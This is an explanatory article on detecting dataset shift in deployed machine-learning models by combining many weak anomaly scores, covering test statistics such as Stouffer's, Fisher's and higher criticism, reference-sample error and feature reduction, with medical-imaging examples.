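# Early warning of dataset shift from many weak anomaly signals

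## What dataset shift is and why one input rarely reveals it

Dataset shift is a difference in distribution between the data used to build a machine-learning model and the data it receives in use. Developers train the model on example inputs, such as X-ray images, paired with labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", and adjust it until its predictions match the labels. The accuracy they then measure holds for data like those examples. When the incoming data change, accuracy can drop without any visible sign, because the model still produces predictions in the usual format. A monitor is a program that compares incoming inputs with stored ones and raises an alarm when the two no longer match.

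Breast screening is a typical case. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026), Kelly, Wilson and colleagues ran Google's mammogram-reading system on the screening images of 115,973 women in the UK. The system would have recalled 6.3% of women for further examination on images from an older Hologic machine and 10.9% on images from a newer one. A hospital that replaced the older machine with the newer one might see recalls rise by about 70%, and it could not quickly find out whether the extra recalls were right. The researchers needed 39 months of follow-up to determine which women had cancer.

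The images, by contrast, are available on the first day, which is the appeal of monitoring inputs. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, add an engineering argument that performance can hold steady while conditions drift and then collapse suddenly, like a bolt that loosens for months before falling out. Anyone who monitors only the success rate learns of the problem after the collapse.

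### Covariate, label and concept shift

Each input x has a label y. The original data come from the source distribution, p, and the data arriving in deployment come from the target distribution, q. Both cover pairs (x, y), and the standard types of shift differ in which part of the pair changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change while the relation from input to label stays fixed, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y|x). Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The cause can be mundane, such as a blurred camera or a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit.

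Label shift is a change in how common each label is, while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same: q(x, y) = q(y) p(x|y). For example, pneumonia might become twice as frequent among a hospital's patients, while chest X-rays of pneumonia look the same as they did last year.

Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relation between inputs and labels. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising shifts, mentions the example of sepsis prediction, where the same patient record can get a different label when doctors switch diagnostic criteria from SIRS to SOFA.

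The names for these shifts vary. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) lists "population drift" as another name for covariate shift, and "prior probability shift" and "target shift" as other names for label shift. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change of scanner an "acquisition shift" and a change in class definitions an "annotation shift". Real changes also mix the types. For example, a new clinic may bring both a new scanner and sicker patients.

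Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even though the true relation between input and label has not changed. The model only approximates that relation, and the approximation may be poor for inputs outside the range where it had plenty of training examples.

Label shift changes the distribution of inputs, so a monitor could in principle detect it without labels. Suppose half of all pneumonia images show some visible feature, compared with a tenth of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the feature appears in 14% of images (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1). If 20% have it, the feature appears in 18%. Concept shift can occur without changing the distribution of inputs, in which case unlabelled data cannot reveal it.

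### Anomaly scores and their overlap

Images and patient records are hard to compare directly, so most monitors first reduce each input to an anomaly score, a number that tends to be higher when the input is unusual.

The simplest anomaly score uses classifier confidence. A classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the possible labels, and a low top probability counts as a sign of an unfamiliar input. Predictive entropy uses all the probabilities and equals −Σ p_c ln p_c, summed over the labels c. For three labels with probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11. For 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1.03, close to the maximum of 1.10. A density model estimates how probable each input is under the source distribution and gives improbable inputs high scores. Distance scores use features, the list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input just before its final prediction.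 The score is the distance from the new input's features to those of, for example, its twentieth-nearest neighbour in the training data.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input that does not come from the source distribution. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) explains that detecting one requires only a scoring function and a threshold, with inputs accepted on one side of the threshold and rejected on the other. The difficulty is choosing the threshold.

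Take an artificial example. On normal inputs the score follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On shifted inputs it follows the same curve, moved up by half a standard deviation. The two curves overlap heavily, and each threshold gives a different bad bargain:

| Flag inputs scoring above | Normal inputs flagged | Shifted inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 12.6% |
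| 0.25 | 40% | 60% |
| −0.34 | 63% | 80% |

A high threshold misses nearly every shifted input, and one low enough to catch most of them also flags most normal inputs. The problem is worse when few inputs have shifted. Among 10,000 inputs of which 100 are shifted, the threshold of 1.64 flags about 495 normal inputs and 13 shifted ones, so a person would have to check about 40 flags for each shifted input found. The threshold performs badly because the two curves are so close together. If they were four standard deviations apart, the same threshold would catch 99% of the shifted inputs.

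Real scores cover this whole range. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) identifies 655 photographs in ImageNet-1k, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, that belong to none of those classes. One is a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) filed under "electric ray". With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, one strong classifier still passed 65.0% of the misfiled images as normal, even using the best of 21 scores. The same classifier passed only 1.2% of an easy set of plant photographs, again using the best score for that set. The misfiled photographs are hard by construction, since each had already fooled the people who built the collection. Still, shifts that begin gently are likely to look more like the misfiled photographs than the plant photographs.

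Outside photography, the scores of normal and OOD inputs can overlap almost completely. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested 15 detectors on models that predict the properties of materials. The detectors had to pick out materials of a kind missing from the training data, such as carbides or cubic crystals. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The best detector averaged 0.531 over 264 settings, compared with 0.64 in the artificial example above.

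Settings varied widely around that average. The best detector's median was 0.507, and it exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings, so in most of them it picked up almost no signal. Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers on the correct labels to see whether the features held any usable information. In some settings these classifiers separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the detectors had missed a signal that was there. In others even the trained classifiers failed. This difference matters because combining many inputs can help only in settings where there is at least a weak signal to add up.

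### An unusual input and a changed distribution

An unusual input and a change in the distribution can each occur without the other. An X-ray of a patient with very rare anatomy is unusual, but the source distribution always included such patients. If pneumonia becomes twice as common, the distribution has changed even though every image is of a familiar kind.

One observation cannot show whether the inputs as a whole have shifted. A score that only one normal input in a hundred reaches will still occur about 100 times in a stream of 10,000 normal inputs a day. In the artificial example, a score of 2 is only 2.4 times as probable for a shifted input as for a normal one. After seeing that score, an operator who had put the chance that all inputs had shifted at one in a thousand should raise it to roughly one in four hundred, which is still too low to justify stopping a hospital's software.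 Even an input that is certainly OOD, such as a holiday snapshot in a folder of mammograms, proves only that something went wrong with that input, and doesn't show whether the next thousand will be like it.

Luo and colleagues also argue that without several samples, one cannot tell whether the distribution has shifted or the system has merely met a rare event. Their method is designed for robots and aircraft that repeat a task many times, and they therefore offer it to inform decisions about later runs, not to trigger an emergency stop during a run. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) note in *Failing Loudly* that with a single example from the target distribution, the problem reduces to anomaly detection. Conversely, they note that their own shift detectors, which compare whole samples, cannot decide whether any given input is in or out of distribution.

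### The terms of a statistical test

A statistical test for whether the distribution has changed starts from the null hypothesis, written p(x) = q(x), which assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones.

The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It can be calculated by counting stored normal scores. If 9 out of 999 are at least as high as the new score, the new score has a p-value of (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.01. This does not mean there is a 1% probability that nothing has changed, because that probability also depends on how likely a shift was beforehand and how likely such a score would be after one.

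A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when no shift has happened. (Rozumnyi and colleagues use "false positives" to mean OOD images that pass as normal, which are misses in monitoring terms.) Power is the probability that a test detects a particular shift when that shift has happened. The second row of the table above describes a test on one input, with a false-alarm probability of 5% and a power of 12.6%. When a test has low power for a shift, the absence of an alarm is poor evidence that the shift hasn't happened.

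When inputs arrive one after another in a stream, the speed of detection matters too. Detection delay is the number of inputs between the start of the shift and the alarm. According to Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, a monitor should keep the probability of a false alarm below a set level, however long it runs, and make the delay short within that limit. Luo and colleagues point out that a designer can cap the false-alarm probability for any data but can't guarantee a short delay for every shift, because a shift may be so small that hardly any test could tell apart the distributions before and after it.

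### The steps of a monitor

A monitor starts with a reference sample, which is stored data from the source distribution. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) compare new images with data representative of those used to validate the model. In their chest X-ray experiments, they compared 100 to 1,000 new images with 2,000 stored ones. The choice of reference affects which data look shifted. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected data on 498 mammography systems in the UK and found up to seven versions of the workstation software in use on a single model of machine. If the reference images all come from one version, images from a clinic that uses another may look shifted from the first day.

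Next, a fixed function turns each input, old or new, into an anomaly score or a short list of features. The monitor then compares new values with reference values. It may collect a batch of consecutive inputs, called a window, and apply a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Or it may update a running measure of evidence after every input. The monitor raises an alarm when the evidence passes a preset threshold.

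An alarm means that the data differ from the reference, but people still have to find the cause and check whether accuracy has fallen. The cause matters because each remedy is meant for a particular kind of change. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that correcting for a change in disease frequency may badly damage a model's calibration (the match between its stated probabilities and actual frequencies) if the real cause is a change in the images. Sometimes staff already know the cause, such as a new scanner. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation, and suggests running some of the same slides through the old and new systems to compare the results.

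The response in the breast-screening study was more modest. Kelly and colleagues also ran the system at 12 London sites, without letting it influence care, and after about two weeks they checked the recall rates, the main figure available that early. The system was recalling 11.3% and 12.3% of women at the two screening services involved, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. The team adjusted the threshold, aiming for a recall rate no more than two percentage points above that reader's. In the following weeks the system's rate fell to 6.7% at one service, just within the target, but was still 10% at the other, more than twice the human rate.

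## How weak evidence adds up across many inputs

An anomaly score that barely separates shifted inputs from normal ones can still reveal a shift when a monitor averages it over a large window of inputs. Random variation in individual scores largely cancels out, while a small change in the same direction on every score remains. However, the average does not show which inputs are unusual.

### Why the average works

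Suppose the scores of normal inputs follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a shift raises every score by d, the scores of shifted inputs follow N(d, 1). A monitor can put its scores on this scale by subtracting the mean of the stored normal scores and dividing by their standard deviation.

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn shifted input scores higher than a randomly drawn normal one. The shifted score minus the normal score follows a bell curve with mean d and variance 2, because the variances of independent quantities add. The AUROC is therefore Φ(d/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from N(0, 1) falls below z. An AUROC of 0.55, only slightly better than chance, corresponds to a d of about 0.1777.

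The average of n independent scores has a standard error of 1/√n. The shift moves the average's expected value from 0 to d, a change of d√n standard errors. Multiplying the average by √n gives a z-score, which follows N(0, 1) if nothing has changed and N(d√n, 1) after the shift.

To keep the probability of a false alarm at 0.001, the monitor should raise an alarm only when the z-score exceeds 3.09. For 90% power, the expected z-score must be 1.28 higher, at 4.37. Setting the expected z-score, d√n, equal to 4.37 gives n = (4.37/d)², which is about 605 inputs for an AUROC of 0.55.

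| Inputs in the window | Expected z-score after the shift | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 3.1 | 50% |
| 605 | 4.4 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 99.4% |

These figures are for a single test of one window. A monitor that tests window after window has many more chances to raise a false alarm, so it needs a sequential test.

The individual scores don't have to follow a bell curve. By the central limit theorem, the average of many independent scores roughly does, as long as a few huge scores don't dominate it. The value d is then the change in the mean, measured in standard deviations.

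Halving d quadruples the number of inputs needed. The earlier example, with d = 0.5, needs about 77. The best detector that Yu and colleagues tested on materials had an average AUROC of 0.531, which would require about 1,600 inputs in this model. Its median AUROC of 0.507 would require about 31,000, if such a small margin over chance is a real signal.

By the same reasoning, the average score of a window of n inputs distinguishes shifted windows from normal ones with an AUROC of Φ(d√n/√2). *Combine and Conquer* (Dadalto, Alberge and colleagues, 2024) reports a score with an AUROC of 0.93 on single images. For that score, the formula predicts almost perfect separation in windows of eight images, and the paper reports perfect separation at that size.

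Averaging the scores takes far fewer inputs to detect a shift than counting flags. With a threshold of 1.64, the monitor in the worked example flags 5% of normal inputs and 7.1% of shifted ones. Tracking the share of flagged inputs would need about 2,250 inputs to reach the same target, because it ignores the difference between scores of 1.7 and 4, which are both flagged, and between −2 and 1.6, which are not.

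### When only some inputs have shifted

A new scanner or a new group of users may at first account for only a small part of the traffic. If a fraction ε of inputs is affected, the average moves by εd instead of d, and the required number of inputs becomes (4.37/(εd))². With 10% affected, the worked example requires about 60,500 inputs, a hundred times as many as when every input is affected. With 1% affected, it requires about six million.

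The window of 60,500 inputs contains about 6,050 affected ones, ten times as many as would be enough on their own. The other 54,450 add noise but no signal, so a monitor that can separate the two groups even roughly needs far fewer inputs. Suppose the affected inputs all come from one of ten equally busy clinics. A monitor that tests each clinic separately has ten chances of a false alarm, so it should allow each test a false-alarm probability of only 0.0001. The test for the affected clinic then needs about 790 inputs, and the ten clinics together supply about 7,900 in that time.

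Testing groups of inputs separately works only if the grouping matches the cause of the shift. If the same software update has altered a tenth of the images at every clinic, splitting the data by clinic makes detection harder, because each test has fewer inputs and a stricter threshold.

### Correlated inputs

The calculation so far assumes independent inputs, and real inputs often have something in common. Images taken on the same day may share a room temperature, a technician or a machine calibration that drifts slightly from one day to the next. Suppose any two scores in the window have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is then (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n instead of 1/n. The effective sample size, the number of independent inputs that would give an equally precise average, is

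n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, the equivalent number of independent inputs approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. With a correlation of only 0.01, the 605 inputs of the worked example provide as much evidence as 86 independent ones, and a billion inputs provide as much as just under 100. The expected z-score, correctly calculated, therefore levels off at 0.178 × √100, or about 1.8, and the power levels off at 9.5%, so adding inputs cannot raise the power to the 90% target.

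The ceiling is easier to understand if we treat each score as the sum of two parts. One part is particular to the input and has variance 0.99. The other is common to the whole window and has variance 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over many inputs shrinks the first part toward zero but doesn't reduce the second. A shift of 0.18 is only 1.8 times the standard deviation of the common part, so a window with no shift can look like a shifted one if its common part happens to be high.

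A monitor that ignores the correlation raises too many alarms. If it treats the 605 inputs as independent and keeps its threshold at 3.09, its false-alarm probability is 12% instead of 0.1%. With 60,500 inputs, the probability is 45%. Larger windows make the problem worse because the monitor counts differences that come and go by themselves as increasingly strong evidence of shift. A correlation of 0.01 is easy to overlook because it can't be seen in any one pair of inputs.

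Collecting data over more days can help even when adding more inputs per day does not. If the common part varies independently from day to day, a day with 1,000 inputs provides as much evidence as about 91 independent inputs, and seven days are enough to reach the target. Collecting 100,000 inputs a day would barely shorten this.

Correlation that fades with distance is less damaging. Suppose each video frame's score has correlation 0.9 with the next frame's, 0.81 with the one after that, and so on. For long stretches, the effective sample size is then n/19, where n is the number of frames. The worked example needs about 11,500 frames instead of 605 independent inputs, but the effective sample size keeps growing without limit as frames are added.

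### Adding up log likelihood ratios

Averaging happens to be the best possible method for the bell curves in the worked example. The general method uses likelihood ratios. For a score x, the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) compares how probable the score is under the target distribution and under the source distribution. For independent inputs the ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

Λ = Σ ln[q(x_i)/p(x_i)].

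By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a test that raises an alarm when Λ is large has the highest power of all tests with the same false-alarm probability. For the two bell curves, each term of Λ equals dx − d²/2. Λ therefore depends on the data only through the sum of the scores, so a test based on their average is equally powerful.

The expected value of one term after the shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p:

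D(q‖p) = ∫ q(x) ln[q(x)/p(x)] dx.

The divergence D(q‖p) measures how much evidence one input adds on average when the data has shifted. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. When nothing has changed, the log-likelihood ratios average −D(p‖q), so their sum drifts downward. For the two bell curves, both divergences equal d²/2, or 0.0158 in the worked example. Over 605 inputs this adds up to about 9.6, so a typical shifted window is e^9.6, or roughly 14,000, times as probable under the shift as without it.

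For small shifts of any shape, the number of inputs needed to reach the target is about 9.6 divided by the divergence. In the earlier example, pneumonia doubled from 10% to 20% of patients, which raised the share of images with a visible feature from 14% to 18%. The divergence is then 0.18 ln(0.18/0.14) + 0.82 ln(0.82/0.86), or 0.0062, so a monitor that recorded only this feature would need about 1,500 images.

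Any step that simplifies the input can lower the divergence but never raise it. In the worked example, converting the scores to flags at a threshold of 1.64 lowers the divergence from 0.0158 to 0.0042, which is why counting flags requires more inputs. Converting an image to a score may already have removed far more of the divergence.

### Combining p-values

A monitor can calculate likelihood ratios only if the target distribution is known, and it usually isn't. But the monitor can calculate a p-value for each input from the stored scores of normal inputs alone. If nothing has changed, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the original scores. Statisticians have several ways to combine these p-values into one test.

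Stouffer's method converts each p-value back into a z-score, Φ⁻¹(1 − p), adds the z-scores and divides by √n. According to the *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2007), it first appeared in a footnote to a 1949 study of soldiers. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p and compares the total with a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The minimum method uses only the smallest p-value and raises an alarm if it is below α/n, where α is the permitted false-alarm probability. Dividing by n is the Bonferroni correction, which allows for the n chances of finding a small value.

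Fisher's sum responds more than Stouffer's to a few very small p-values. A p-value of 0.05 contributes 1.6 to Stouffer's sum and 6.0 to Fisher's, while a p-value of 0.0001 contributes 3.7 and 18.4. The minimum method uses only the smallest p-value.

A 1954 result showed that every reasonable method of combining p-values is the best one against some alternative. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) builds on this to show which kind of change suits each method. Stouffer's method is the most powerful when the scores follow a bell curve and all move by the same amount, where it is equivalent to averaging them. Fisher's method is the most powerful for some positive quantities that grow, such as exponentially distributed waiting times that become longer. Distances are also positive, so Fisher's method may suit distance scores better than it suits bell-shaped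 confidence scores.

The choice matters most when the anomalies are few and strong. The table gives the approximate power of each method, at a false-alarm probability of 0.001, for the worked example and for a window in which ten inputs have moved by four standard deviations:

| Method | 605 inputs, all moved by 0.18 | 10,000 inputs, ten moved by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | 90% | 0.4% |
| Fisher | 80% | 2% |
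| Minimum with Bonferroni | 0.2% | 71% |

In the second window, the ten anomalies raise the average by only 0.4 standard errors, too little to distinguish from the noise in the other 9,990 scores. The minimum method instead raises an alarm for any single score above 5.2, which a normal input almost never reaches. Each of the ten anomalies has an 11.5% chance of exceeding 5.2, so the chance that at least one does is 71%. In the first window, the same method is nearly useless because no score stands out.

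Heard and Rubin-Delanchy consider the minimum p-value very hard to justify in practice. They could prove it optimal only under a contrived condition, in which every other p-value must be larger than the smallest one, and in their simulations it was effectively unable to detect one of the changes. But their simulations drew all the p-values from the same altered distribution, which is reasonable when combining studies of one treatment but not when monitoring a data stream in which most inputs are still normal.

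*Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares two tests for anomalies among p scores. One uses the largest score, and the other uses the sum of the squared scores, which works whether scores move up or down. A single anomaly must be about √(2 ln p) standard deviations in size for the maximum to reveal it, and about p^(1/4) for the sum of squares. For 10,000 scores, that is 4.3 for the maximum and 10 for the sum of squares. But when more than about √p scores are affected, the sum of squares is essentially optimal.

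If the direction of the change is known, squaring the scores takes many more inputs than averaging them. In the worked example, suppose half the scores move up by 0.18 and half move down by the same amount. The average doesn't change, and the only sign of the shift is a 3% increase in variance. Detecting that increase with the sum of squares takes about 38,000 inputs, compared with 605 to detect a change in the average when all the scores move the same way.

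Some changes make scores less extreme than usual. Magnani, Sesia and Solari (2023), in *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing*, simulated an adversary who draws three normal inputs at a time and keeps the one closest to a detector's decision boundary. Each kept input is unremarkable, but their scores together are bunched too closely. Five standard tests, including Fisher's and one based on average p-values, failed to detect these inputs. A sixth test, which first estimates the distribution of the outliers' scores from the data, detected them.

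Magnani and colleagues show that running all six tests and reporting the most striking result inflates the false-alarm rate, because it uses the same data to choose the test and to supply the evidence. They instead choose the test on a pool that mixes stored and new inputs without marking which are which, then compare the two groups. They applied this method to simulated particle collisions, in test sets of 10,000 events of which up to 15% were of an unusual type. Testing the events collectively was more informative than trying to pick out the unusual ones individually, especially with Fisher's method or average p-values.

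A monitor can also combine several scores for the same input. Dadalto and colleagues combined the p-values from 14 detectors for each image, then compared windows of three images with a reference set. When all three images were of unfamiliar classes, Fisher's method reached an AUROC of 0.957, Stouffer's 0.955 and the minimum p-value 0.815. One would expect this pattern if most detectors respond a little to each unfamiliar image. The 14 p-values are correlated because they describe the same image, so the researchers stretched the chi-squared distribution to match the mean and variance of Fisher's sum on normal data.

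### Higher criticism and the limits of detection

There are also shifts that are too rare for the average and too weak for the minimum. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures*, developed a statistic for them from an idea of the statistician John Tukey. Tukey told of a young psychologist who ran 250 tests and was proud that 11 were significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague pointed out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the excess in standard deviations:

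√n × (fraction significant at 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95).

The psychologist's result is −0.43, whereas a value of 2 or more would suggest that something is going on.

Nobody knows in advance whether 5% is the best level at which to look for the excess. Donoho and Jin therefore try all levels and take the largest result. With the p-values in increasing order, p(1) to p(n), the higher criticism statistic is

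HC = max over i of √n × (i/n − p(i)) / √(p(i)(1 − p(i))),

where i usually runs over the smaller half of the p-values. The very smallest ones make this erratic. In a later review, Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, often recommend leaving out p-values below 1/n. For a false-alarm probability of 0.001, this lowers the alarm threshold from about 30 to about 5.

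One simulation in the 2004 paper has a million scores, of which 1,000 come from a bell curve shifted up by 2.04. The average rises by only two standard errors, which gives a power of 15% at a false-alarm probability of 0.001. The minimum method has a power of about 4%, because the Bonferroni correction for a million p-values requires a score of about 6, which only about one affected input in 27,000 reaches. The shift is easier to detect by counting scores above 3.4. About 337 normal inputs reach that level, give or take 18, and the affected inputs add about 86, an excess of 4.7 standard deviations. Over 100 repetitions, the higher criticism values with and without the affected inputs were well separated. Even so, a false-alarm probability of 0.001 requires a higher criticism threshold of 5, at which the chance of detection is close to 50%. A false-alarm probability of 5% requires a threshold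 of only about 3.3.

The affected inputs in this simulation can be detected as a group but not identified individually. Of the roughly 423 inputs that score above 3.4, only one in five is affected. An operator looking for the cause would still do far better to search those inputs than a random sample, in which one in a thousand is affected.

Donoho and Jin describe exactly when such detection is possible in the limit of very large samples. They write the affected fraction as n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the size of the effect as √(2r ln n). The detection boundary is

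- r = β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4.

As n grows, the best test's probabilities of a false alarm and of a miss both go to zero above this boundary, while below it every test's performance approaches random guessing. For a million inputs, the boundary is an effect of 1.7 standard deviations if about 250 inputs are affected, 2.6 if 32 are, and 3.6 if only four are. Identifying the affected inputs individually requires larger effects.

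A likelihood ratio test reaches the boundary only if its designer knows both the affected fraction and the size of the effect. Higher criticism reaches it without that information. The minimum method also reaches it when very few inputs are affected (β of at least 3/4), but falls short for smaller β. Fisher's method fails for all β between 1/2 and 1. When β is below 1/2, enough inputs are affected for sums and averages to work well.

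The boundary is a poor guide to what monitors can detect at the sample sizes they have. Donoho and Jin took one case above the boundary (r = 0.05, β = 1/2) and calculated the excess at the level where it should be clearest under their theory. Even with ten billion inputs, 100,000 of them affected, the expected excess is 2.29, below the roughly 2.50 that higher criticism typically reaches by chance.

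The theory also assumes that inputs are independent and equally informative. Donoho and Jin's review cites work showing that higher criticism can perform badly when scores are strongly correlated, and describes a version that first transforms the data to account for known correlations. Chan's *Thresholding the Higher Criticism Test Statistic for Optimality in a Heterogeneous Setting* (2023) considers items that carry different amounts of evidence. For example, a small change in a rate is easier to detect from a count of 500 than from a count of 5. Chan proves that the ordinary statistic is no longer optimal in such cases, but that leaving out the items with too little data makes it optimal again. A text monitor might therefore leave out very short messages.

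### Errors in the reference sample

Until now the distribution of normal scores has been known exactly. In practice a monitor estimates it from a reference sample of m stored inputs, and that estimate has its own error. The difference between the new average and the reference average has variance 1/n + 1/m, so the expected z-score is

d / √(1/n + 1/m).

With 2,000 stored inputs, the number Roschewitz and colleagues used for chest X-rays, the worked example needs about 870 new inputs instead of 605. With 1,000 stored inputs, it needs about 1,530. With 605 or fewer, the target cannot be reached, because no number of new inputs can correct an error in the reference sample. If only 10% of inputs are affected, the reference sample must contain more than 60,500 inputs. Magnani and colleagues derive the same loss of efficiency for a class of rank-based tests. When the two samples are the same size,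 such a test is half as efficient as the best test possible when the distributions are fully known.

The p-values of new inputs are correlated because they are all computed from the same reference sample. If that sample's scores happen to be a little low, every new input looks a little too unusual. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that, with a reference sample of m inputs, the p-values of any two normal inputs have a correlation of exactly 1/(m + 2). By the formula for correlated inputs, the effective sample size cannot exceed m + 2, however many new inputs arrive.

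A test that ignores this raises too many false alarms. Bates and colleagues calculated that when Fisher's method has a nominal false-alarm probability of 5%, the real probability is 20.5% if there are three times as many new inputs as stored ones, and it approaches 50% as that ratio grows. Their correction divides the amount by which Fisher's sum exceeds its expected value of 2n by √(1 + γ), where γ is the ratio of new to stored inputs, and then compares the adjusted sum with the usual threshold.

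The 20.5% figure is an average over all possible reference samples, but a hospital has only one and keeps using it. At the same three-to-one ratio, the uncorrected test raises a false alarm more than 70% of the time for the worst tenth of reference samples. To staff, the repeated alarms would look like a persistent shift.

Tests that rely on extreme scores need the largest reference samples. With m stored inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). With 10,000 new inputs and a false-alarm probability of 0.001, the minimum method in the earlier table needs a p-value below one in ten million to raise an alarm, so it needs about ten million stored inputs. With only 1,000, it could not raise an alarm however strange an input was. A designer can get around this by fitting a curve to the highest scores among the stored inputs and extrapolating, but then the false-alarm rate depends on whether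 the curve is accurate in a range with no data to check it.

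## Which features to monitor and which tests to run

The calculations so far gave each input a single score, but even a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, and a mammogram contains millions. Comparing all of these numbers with the reference sample would make a given shift harder to detect, because most of them would show no sign of it and would only add random variation.

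Suppose a monitor records 3,072 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a shift moves the mean of one of them by 0.18, as in the worked example. The monitor computes a z-score for each feature's average and sums the squares. It needs about 11,400 inputs to reach 90% power at a false-alarm probability of 0.001. With only 32 features, including the one that moved, it needs about 1,600. With that feature alone it needs about 660, slightly more than the earlier 605 because squaring ignores the direction of the change.

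Most monitors reduce each input to a short list of features before running a test. This helps only if the features preserve what changed in the input. Rabanser and colleagues point out that many different inputs reduce to the same features, so one can always construct a shift that leaves the distribution of the features unchanged. They speculate that such shifts are very unlikely unless an adversary designs them.

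### Ways of reducing an input

Principal components analysis finds the directions in which the stored data vary most and records each input's position along the first few. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which accounted for about 80% of the variance. The method takes little computation, but a shift may not lie along the directions of greatest variance. A failing sensor, for example, might add equal noise to all 3,072 pixel values, and the 32 components would contain only about 1% of that noise.

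An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks. An encoder compresses the image to a short code, and a decoder produces an approximation of the image from the code. Codes can capture more complicated patterns than principal components. But training minimises the reconstruction error over all pixels, so a code may describe the background well and leave out a small lesion.

If the monitored model is a classifier, its softmax outputs, the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels, are another short list of features. The model already computes them, and they relate directly to its task. Tests on these probabilities won't detect a change in the images that doesn't affect them.

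An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. *LargeMonitor* (2026) takes embeddings from DINO or CLIP, image networks that other researchers trained on large general collections. It keeps the network frozen so that the features stay comparable while the monitored model continues to learn. For *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues trained their own encoder because road-test records are sequences of varying length that describe several vehicles and the road.

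Text has no obvious list of features, so researchers usually compare texts through embeddings. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared samples of 1,000 prompts that people sent to chatbots. One of its measures, MAUVE, divides the space of embeddings into regions and compares how often the prompts in each sample fall into each region. A value near 0 means a large difference. MAUVE averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods and 0.05 between prompts from different places.

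The smallest set of features to monitor is a single anomaly score. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a classifier on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another. The classifier's highest class probability distinguished single photographs from the two collections with an AUROC of 0.724. If the scores were normally distributed, a window of about 27 photographs would reach the target of 90% power. However, a single score can't detect a shift that doesn't change it.

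### Black-box shift detection

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a classifier that labels about 0.1% of chest X-rays as pneumonia for months, then 5% in January. Since the classifier is the same, the X-rays must have changed. Their method, black-box shift detection, compares the classifier's predictions on old and new inputs. They prove that under label shift, the true label frequencies have changed if and only if the predicted label frequencies have.

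The proof is short. Let ŷ be the predicted label. The prediction depends on the true label y only through the image, and label shift leaves the images within each class unchanged. The classifier therefore makes each kind of mistake as often as before, so q(ŷ|y) = p(ŷ|y). The frequency of each prediction in the new data is then

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ|y) q(y), summed over the true labels y.

The values p(ŷ|y) form the classifier's confusion matrix, which developers can estimate from labelled source data. If this matrix is invertible, only one set of true label frequencies can produce a given set of predicted label frequencies. The proof also requires every label in the new data to occur in the source data.

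Suppose a classifier flags 80% of pneumonia images and 10% of healthy ones. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, it flags 17% of images (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1). If 20% have it, it flags 24%. Someone who observes 24% can work backwards to the true frequency: (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. The classifier overstates how common pneumonia is in both cases, but the correction works as long as its error rates are stable and known.

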